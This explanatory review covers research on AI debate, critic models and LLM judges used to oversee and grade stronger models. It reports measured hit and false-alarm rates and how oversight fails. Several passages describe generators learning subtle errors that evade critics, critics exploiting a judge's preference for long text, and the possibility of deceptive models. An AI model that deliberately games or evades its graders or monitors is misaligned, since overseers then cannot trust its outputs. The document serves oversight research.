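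A second theorem allows for disagreement among human raters. In one example, the generator reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. It must also predict what share of raters would see the flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters vote, and the generator wins if the share is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate raises those odds.

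The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how far the final result can move when the probabilities of individual judgments move slightly. K can be as large as T when small changes at many steps add up. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires millions of judgments of the disputed step, a number that is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the work.

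*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains a larger difficulty: an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for the model to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short. For a big change to a program, the generator would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The theorems also assume that people are right apart from random disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong on particular kinds of question, and a generator in training would be most likely to exploit that weakness.

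### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short and no longer requires the critic to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the generator breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the critic gives a probability for each. The generator then picks one subclaim, marks the critic's probability as too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. At the end, a person judges the last claim. If the generator chose the right direction, it gains in proportion to the critic's error; otherwise it loses. In earlier rounds, the generator can also gain by showing that the critic's new probabilities don't fit its earlier one.

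Suppose the generator offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true, but argues that the conclusion fails because one of them is false. If the generator picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. An obfuscated argument no longer helps the generator, because it can't locate the error either.

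Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a generator in this game is guaranteed a minimum average payoff against any critic if it answers correctly and can also answer all its own subclaims. In grading, this protects right answers from being marked wrong. They also proved that if a generator often answers wrongly, some critic can hold its average payoff below that minimum using computation comparable to the generator's, which keeps wrong answers from passing.

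The protection for right answers depends on a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of those favorable studies, so ρ = 4. A nine-step proof fails if any step is wrong, so ρ = 9. The guaranteed minimum shrinks quickly as ρ rises, and the number of debates needed to distinguish honest from dishonest play in training grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With d = 5, that is about 32 debates for ρ = 2 and 59,000 for ρ = 9.

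Mathematical proofs are thus a poor fit for the method, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to software that checks formal proofs. This is inconvenient for experimenters, who favor mathematics because it has answer keys. The theorem also shows only that a good enough critic exists. Its proof uses the true answers to construct the critic, so it doesn't show how to train one. The first version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

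When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in the blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that it did not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both if they are unstable. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He added that the method needs a critic that knows what the generator knows, since a stronger generator could make arguments the critic cannot counter. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits the protocol with avoiding obfuscation only where an argument can be broken into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

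### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

All of this assumes a competent judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried to make judging easier with a prover-verifier game, which trains a generator to write solutions that a small model, the verifier, can check. A second, "sneaky" generator learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, exposing weaknesses that training can then correct. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, such games are designed to produce reasoning that is easy to follow, not true conclusions. They have no critic that writes objections, and the sneaky generator's reward depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. They are relevant to grading mainly as a way to make a judge harder to fool in subjects that have an answer key.

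Another hope is that judging gets easier with each further level of criticism. A reader who can't assess a proof may be able to assess a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 college graduates, using 64 multiple-choice questions for each task. Some participants answered the questions, others read two answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict, and a third group read two answers and two critiques before deciding. Each decision in the third group drew on five people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among answers or critiques that took about the same total effort.

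| Task | Answering alone | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the gain disappears when compared with the vote. One question is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the critiques of critiques beat the vote by more than one question only in mathematics. There are some signs that the work got easier. On Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes at the highest level, and participants became more confident on every task.

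The results with AI answers are mixed. On harder mathematics questions, participants scored 44% alone, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, scored 63%. Participants reached 69% after reading the model's answers and 70% after also reading its critiques, so people could improve on a model that outscored them when they worked alone. When critiques of those critiques were added, they fell back to 66%, and accuracy also dropped at this step in two of the three other tests.

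Models judging their own work gained little in most tests. A smaller Qwen model was right 98.4% of the time when both answers it read were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5% when they differed. It mostly endorsed whatever the two answers agreed on, and did little better than chance when it had to choose. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are weak evidence about them. The study's design matters more for grading than these figures do, because Wen and colleagues did not reward anyone for winning an argument. The human results therefore concern critiques written in good faith, while a critic in training is rewarded for persuading the judge.

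### A simple model of the whole game

The theory requires critiques that always defeat wrong answers and never defeat right ones. Real critics and judges will sometimes fail at both. To illustrate the consequences with invented numbers, suppose a critic has a 0.7 probability of finding a real flaw in a wrong answer and convincing the judge of it, and a 0.2 probability of convincing the judge of a false flaw in a right answer. If n critics work independently and one successful attack is enough to fail an answer, wrong answers fail with probability 1 − 0.3^n and right answers with probability 1 − 0.8^n.

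| Critics | Wrong answers failed | Right answers failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The gap is how much better right answers score than wrong ones on average, which is Gupta and Joshi's factor J for the strength of the training signal. A second critic helps because it catches many of the wrong answers the first one missed. By the third, few wrong answers are left to catch, and the extra attacks mostly lead the judge to reject right answers. If the judge never believed a false objection, every added critic would help, as in the original theory. Critics that are copies of one model will also miss many of the same errors, so in practice both columns would rise more slowly.

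The gap shrinks in large part because one successful critique is enough to fail an answer. If an answer failed only when at least two of three critics succeeded, the gap would be 0.68. But that rule would also pass an answer with a subtle flaw that only one critic found.

Training changes both probabilities. Rewarding the critic for votes against the answer pushes it to think of several objections and submit the one most likely to persuade the judge. A critic that does this with five objections has the same effect as five critics. If training raises the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.3, the gap widens from 0.5 to 0.6, but if it raises them to 0.95 and 0.75, the gap shrinks to 0.2. The gap was probably close to zero in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The generator was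 solving well over half of the problems at about that stage of training, so the critic must have been defeating right answers as well as wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this result unless developers restrict the players.

Training may teach the generator to write correct answers so clearly that false objections fail, which lowers the 0.2. But it can also lower the 0.7, the share of wrong answers the critic catches. Suppose the critic catches 75% of the generator's ordinary mistakes but only 25% of a subtler kind, which makes up a tenth of its wrong answers at first. The average is still 70%. But an answer with a subtle mistake scores 0.75 on average, against 0.25 for an ordinary mistake and 0.80 for a right answer, so training favors it almost as strongly as a right answer. If the subtle kind replaces the ordinary kind and the critic doesn't learn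 to catch it, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

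## How often do critics find real flaws, and how often do they invent them?

A critic's hit rate is the share of flawed answers that it faults, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it faults. Neither rate is enough alone, because a critic can catch every flawed answer by objecting to everything, or avoid false alarms by never objecting. Researchers have often measured the hit rate more carefully than the false alarm rate. They have checked even less often whether a critic that rejects a flawed answer has found the actual flaw.

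### Critiques of summaries

In an early OpenAI experiment, critiques helped readers find 50% more flaws in summaries. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to summarize one aspect of a story or article and to critique model-written summaries. They then fine-tuned language models to imitate both kinds of writing. In one example, the passage describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words identify him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, but according to the critique, the setting is a video game.

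Labelers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the best model's critiques. The summaries were written by the model, by people working honestly, or by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. On the model's summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time and assisted labelers 78%, though the largest increase was in minor flaws. Finding the additional flaws took labelers little extra time.

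The extra flaws might not have been real, since labelers could have accepted an objection just because it sounded plausible. The deliberately misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their writers knew what they had hidden. Assisted labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted ones. The writers also judged whether each critique was valid, and they approved 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. The model's help raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, with almost no loss of accuracy. But labelers had already screened these critiques, so the 71% doesn't show how often the model itself raises false alarms. Saunders and colleagues made the model write a critique even when a summary was perfect.

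Saunders and colleagues also compared the flaws models could detect with the flaws they could explain. Each model could estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw, without naming one. The researchers drew two summaries of the same passage and picked the better one, first using the model's estimates and then using a person's judgment of how severe the flaws in the model's critiques were. If a model could explain every flaw it detected, the critiques should have worked at least as well as the estimates.

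Critiques worked less well on summaries, and the gap was about as wide for the largest model as for the smallest. The same was true of finding values that satisfy a logical formula, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. One possible reason for the gap on summaries is that a model might recognize a careless writer's style without knowing what the writer got wrong. This hunch could help a model that only gives scores, but a critic can't turn it into an objection that a judge could check.

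### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code, using reinforcement learning on contractors' ratings of its critiques. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each as if they had caught it in a review, so that they would know what each bug was, though a model might never make such bugs itself. They also tested the critic on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself and a contractor had already noticed. These are more typical than the inserted bugs, but easier to spot because someone had already found them, and usually less serious.

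One task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. For natural bugs, contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the model's to a human's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the human reviews being shorter, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries. They expected that some people could still outperform the models.

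The human reviews had a large advantage in accuracy, with far fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic's chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims it made, and so did its chance of including a spurious one. They built a way to adjust this. The system generates 28 candidate critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

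CriticGPT's critiques averaged two comments with a small bonus and five with a large one. The longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would train the best generator, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better balance than any setting of the bonus. They often deleted comments, and their critiques were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented bugs.

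CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must reflect errors that people had missed, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the critic selected which answers were reviewed and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was either minor or not there.

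### Flaws that experts have marked

Newer benchmarks show more clearly whether critics find the right flaw, because experts have marked the error in each flawed answer. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to judge each solution and describe any error. Another model then compared each description with the expert's.

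The table gives the best result on four of the sets. The verdict scores are F1 scores for recognizing correct solutions, and the middle column shows what a model would score by accepting every solution. In the programming set, the models judged written arguments about whether a program works.

| Subject | Best verdict score (F1) | F1 from accepting everything | Best rate of naming the marked error |
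|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 0.67 | 87% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.51 | 77% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as accurate as Claude Opus 4's, but was worse at identifying the error. Part of the shortfall comes from the marking, since the same error can be described in several ways. Even when Recchia and colleagues showed OpenAI's o3 the correct science solution beside the flawed one, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time.

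The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly explained the flaw in such an argument 40% of the time, compared with 26% for human programmers. Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier to catch critiques of this kind, which reject a bad answer for an error it doesn't contain.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate hit and false alarm rates for proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training checked 888 model-written proofs of university and doctoral exam problems, distinguishing fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Each model then had to accept or reject the proof and give its reasons, which another model checked against the experts' analysis. The last column below is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is the factor J that Gupta and Joshi use for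 the strength of a training signal.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason | Valid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 17.5% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 0.34 |
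| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 0.34 |

The models that correctly rejected the most proofs also raised the most false alarms. About one in four of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound reason, compared with about one in thirteen for Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected far fewer proofs. The models would probably do better on ordinary proofs than these rates suggest, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs that had received conflicting verdicts when one model checked them several times. Stronger models have also appeared since the tests in mid-2026.

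GPT-5.5's false alarms mostly came from being too strict rather than from inventing flaws outright. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the error analysis, it treated a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Such objections are harder to judge than fabricated ones. A judge can dismiss a claim about a nonexistent division by zero by checking the step, but when a critic correctly says that a proof skips a routine argument, the judge must decide how much that matters.

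Skill at writing proofs only partly carries over to checking them. Kong and colleagues tested 11 models at both tasks on 31 problems. Better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to reject more valid ones. GPT-5.5 seldom left its own proofs incomplete, yet it accepted 25 incomplete proofs by others. A developer can't assume that a generator that has stopped making an error will catch it as a critic.

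### Critics outside the laboratory

Some reviewers of scientific papers already rely on AI critics. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice bad reasoning by using a language model to break the logic of 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. In one paper, a claim to beat text-only systems became a claim to beat all existing models. In another, a score in a table changed from 0.907 to 0.807 and no longer supported the paper's conclusion. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as switching to British spelling or moving tables to the end.

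Twelve automatic reviewers assessed the original papers and the 931 altered versions. For every reviewer, breaking a paper's logic had no significantly greater effect than harmless changes on the number of comments about soundness, how positive the comments were, or the paper's score. Yet the reviews varied considerably even after harmless changes, with only about a quarter to just over half of the points matching those in the original review.

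Dycke and Gurevych checked that their measures could detect a difference by adding an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score, and its reviews did change significantly. Human annotators agreed that 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound. But nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers, who might also overlook one inflated claim in a long paper. The AI reviewers used older models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The result is strong evidence that a fluent review from such a system was a poor indication of whether the paper's argument was sound, but weaker evidence about current models.

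Deployed judges can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the model can detect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a system that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model judged each simulated conversation, and a gate was supposed to stop bad versions of the system. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems in the transcripts, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandling customers' confirmations or losing track of what was in the cart, and the gate caught none.

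The judge flagged more suspected bugs than the gate's results showed. It wrote a note about one in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had boxes only for intent, brand voice and personalization. It put 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations or carts under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate anyway, since it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main fault was in how the judge was connected to the gate.

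Nobody checked how many of the judge's 125 notes were right, but many may have been false alarms. Two people independently read 80 of the conversations. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), whereas the judge had left notes on 57%.

### When bad answers are rare

False alarms matter most when bad answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a critic never misses a bad answer but also objects to 1% of good ones. In 100,000 answers, it catches all 100 bad ones and also objects to 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Its verdict is correct on 99% of all answers, but only 100 of its 1,099 objections, or about 9%, are right.

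A much larger share of the same critic's objections would be right where mistakes are common. The next table shows this share for a hypothetical careful critic and for one with GPT-5.5's rates on the hard proofs.

| Share of answers that are bad | 90% hits, 1% false alarms | 73% hits, 21% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 70% |
| 5% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.3% |

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 judges to check the output of its chatbots and lesson planners, each for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model did not confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures the judges flagged over six months. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right.

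With 21 verdicts per case, the judges had made about 52,000 decisions, so their false alarm rate was just under 8%. That rate was useless here because real failures were so rare, though it would be respectable for a proof checker. The recalibrated judges later confirmed 43 failures, or about one in every 1,200 decisions.

Rohlfs and colleagues changed some of the judge models, rewrote the instructions to fail only clear cases, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. Flags fell to 88, of which 43 were right. The new judges also caught all 570 severe failures written to test them. But those failures were deliberately unmistakable, and they came from the same benchmark used to choose the settings, so the study doesn't show how many borderline failures the judges now miss. Missing borderline failures may be acceptable when a few busy analysts review the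 flags, but it is more dangerous when the verdicts are used as rewards.

In training, false alarms also do more harm as the generator improves. Suppose it writes eight valid proofs of a statement, and a critic with a 21% false alarm rate judges each independently. The critic will reject at least one about 85% of the time. A method like GRPO will then favor whatever distinguishes the accepted proofs from the rejected ones, even though all eight are valid. With a critic like GPT-5.5, the generator might learn to write out routine steps. This could make proofs clearer or merely longer, but it wouldn't make them more correct.

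### What training does to critics

Training can improve a critic even when people don't mark any errors. *SPC* (2025), short for self-play critic, sets two copies of a model against each other on steps of mathematical reasoning. One copy, the saboteur, rewrites a step to introduce a subtle error, and the other, the critic, tries to detect it. Each round rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so the errors become subtler as the critic improves. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with marked errors, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. A critic that saw only sabotaged steps would learn to reject everything, so the training also has to include correct steps.

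Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic when the generator's revised answer is right doesn't teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. This reward seems a natural choice for the many developers who want critiques that help the generator improve its answer. They trained a small critic on school mathematics problems, about two thirds of which the generator could solve at the first attempt, and at first gave it a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer was correct. The critic became cautious, spoiling fewer right answers but correcting few additional wrong ones, because approving an answer that was already right earned the full reward.

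They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This critic became aggressive, and the generator corrected more wrong answers but also continued to abandon right ones. Under either reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Xi and colleagues addressed this by training the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards the critic only for a correct verdict on the original answer. The second also rewards a correct revision, and it preserves what the critic learned in the first stage through a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. The table shows results for the smaller of their two main generators on harder competition problems.

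| Critic's training | Correct verdicts on original answers | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reward for revisions (Retroformer) | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| Reward for revisions (CTRL) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Two stages (Critique-RL) | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Without a critic, the generator got 36.9% of these problems right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right 63.1% of the time. The verdicts of critics trained only on revisions were barely more accurate than that, yet their critiques still improved the answers. A developer who looked only at the revised answers would conclude that these critics worked and might then use them as graders, even though they were nearly useless for grading. The two-stage method needs an answer key during training, which developers lack for the tasks where they most want a critic.

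The choice of training examples also affects how a critic behaves. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker from an open model much smaller than GPT-5.5, and after each change they tested it on 94 proofs held out of training.

| Version of the checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 67.3% | 34.5% |
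| Rewarded for sound reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| More hard proofs added, mostly flawed | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| Repaired, valid proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 85.0% | 20.6% |

Adding hard proofs helped the checker catch more invalid proofs, but it also led the checker to reject over 40% of the valid ones. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, which gave the checker more valid examples. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones and 36.8% of the valid ones. Small differences between results mean little with so few proofs, but the change in the false alarm rate is large.

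In the last row, a single rejection is enough to fail a proof, whereas MagicSchool's judges had to be unanimous to fail a response. Each rule suits its setting, because flawed proofs were common in the benchmark and real failures were uncommon at MagicSchool.

### Flaws meant to escape notice

Most of these hit rates were measured on errors that a model made by accident or that someone planted without trying to fool a particular critic, but training favors errors that the critic misses. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of a deceptive model, or of one trained in debate, may differ from those in their collection.

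The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT give some idea of the difference. They had access to a critic and tried to find bugs that it would miss in at least one of three attempts. They didn't always follow this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler, and both the critics and McAleese's team found them harder to detect. The contractors worked by hand on one program at a time, whereas a training run can try many thousands of answers. Nobody had trained a model to get proofs past GPT-5.5, so its 73% hit rate is better read as a starting value than as a rate that would hold up under training.

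## Does reading a critique make a judge more accurate?

A critic can find a real flaw without changing the grade, because the judge may not believe the objection or may be unable to check it. To measure how much a critique helps, researchers show a judge the same answers with and without it, without training any of the models on the grade. Critiques sometimes make the judge much more accurate, sometimes make no difference, and occasionally make it less accurate. The best evidence suggests that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

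### A mixed record

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the generator may argue for its answer and no critic replies. In the early experiments, researchers usually chose which answer each model defended. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when the generator had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

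Whether debate also beat a judge working alone depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read (recounted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The debaters' quotations gave these judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question itself. This second case is closer to grading, where the judge can usually see the whole answer and lacks only the skill to assess it.

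A more discouraging study by Elasky and Nakasako in February 2026 found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and that a judge that saw only the answers did as well as either or better. In the worst case, a judge that read two programs and a debate between the models that wrote them accepted 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the programs alone. Elasky and Nakasako first blamed credulous judges but later traced much of the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark. For example, one task required a series of dates that included both the first and last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, the judge accepted it, and the benchmark counted the judge as wrong.

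### Critiques of programs and puzzles

*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a more careful test on tasks with more reliable answer keys. The programming problems come from contests and have hidden tests. The logic puzzles come from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

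A strong model writes the answer, the same model acts as critic, and a weaker model from the same family judges. The critic chooses whether to agree with the answer and is not rewarded for persuading the judge. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when it reads the answer alone, the answer with the generator's defense (consultancy), the answer with one critique, and a full debate with rebuttals from both sides.

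| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Answer alone | With defense | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
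| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Compared with consultancy, full debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings and made no measurable difference on the other two. With only about 120 puzzles, the true gain on the first three could be from about 6 to 26 points. On the other two, a gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

The gain on code also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the generator's defense and to trace the program on an example of its own. Simpler instructions improved the larger Qwen judge's performance without a critic but left it about the same with one, which halved debate's advantage to 7 points. The original instructions had led some judges to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case, the generator and critic both described a correct program accurately,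 but the judge rejected it for a fault that the previous line of code explicitly prevented.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The next table shows the judges' mistakes on the three pairings that improved, as a percentage of all answers.

| Judge | Mistake | Answer alone | With defense | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong answer accepted | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| | Right answer rejected | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
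| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wrong answer accepted | 16.0 | 27.7 | 19.2 |
| | Right answer rejected | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Wrong answer accepted | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| | Right answer rejected | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

On the puzzles, the generator's defense helped the judges recognize right answers but also led them to accept wrong ones. Replacing the defense with a critique prevented many of these errors, 8 or 9 per 100 answers for each judge, without making any judge reject more right answers.

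About 26% of the programs in the larger Qwen pairing were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 65% of the wrong programs without a critique and 30% with one. Adding the critique would raise Gupta and Joshi's factor J, the strength of the training signal, from about 0.29 to 0.65. The improvement would be smaller with the simpler instructions.

The Opus judge improved for a different reason. Without a critique, it rejected about a third of the right answers, apparently because it could not solve many of the puzzles itself. With a critique, it rejected almost none of them, though it accepted slightly more wrong answers. The critic was free to agree with the generator, and its agreement seems to have led the judge to accept right answers. A critic rewarded only for votes against the answer, as in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, would have no incentive to agree.

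Rebuttals didn't measurably improve accuracy. On the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of answers. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain from a critique. When the judge on the code tasks read two independent defenses instead of one, its accuracy didn't rise significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell for the smaller one. The arrangement that improved accuracy with the least compute was therefore an answer, one critique and a verdict. These results cover only the accuracy of verdicts, so they don't show whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

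### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to whether they meet two conditions. The critic must classify answers as right or wrong more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of repeating it.

The critic's advantage over the judge varied widely between pairings. The larger Qwen critic rejected about 73% of the wrong programs, while its judge, without a critique, rejected about 35%. Both rejected around 5% of the correct ones. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic rejected about 47% of the wrong programs and the judge alone rejected about 60%, so the judge had little to gain from the critique. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the two were about equal.

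A judge benefits from a critique only if the critic is better at checking answers than the judge is. It isn't enough that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at solving the tasks in all five pairings, solving 60% to 74% of the tasks but classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly.

A Claude Opus model read transcripts and recorded whether each judge had done its own checking. Where critiques helped, the judges had checked in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after reading a critique or a debate. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% of its correct verdicts when it read answers alone, but in only 16% when it also had a critique. The rate for the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61% to 25%. Having a critique to summarize seems to have made these two judges less careful.

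On one contest problem, a critique helped the larger Qwen judge catch an error it had missed without one. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, but the program accepted totals that were too small for any tree. Without the critique, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no error, and marked the program correct. The critic then pointed out that a tree with n nodes has a total of at least 2n − 1. The judge derived this limit itself, found that the program would accept a total below 5 for a tree with three nodes, and rejected the program.

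The gpt-oss judge rejected an equally useful objection. The program it was grading printed 4 for an input of 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named this input, though it misreported what the program would print. The judge then wrote out a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

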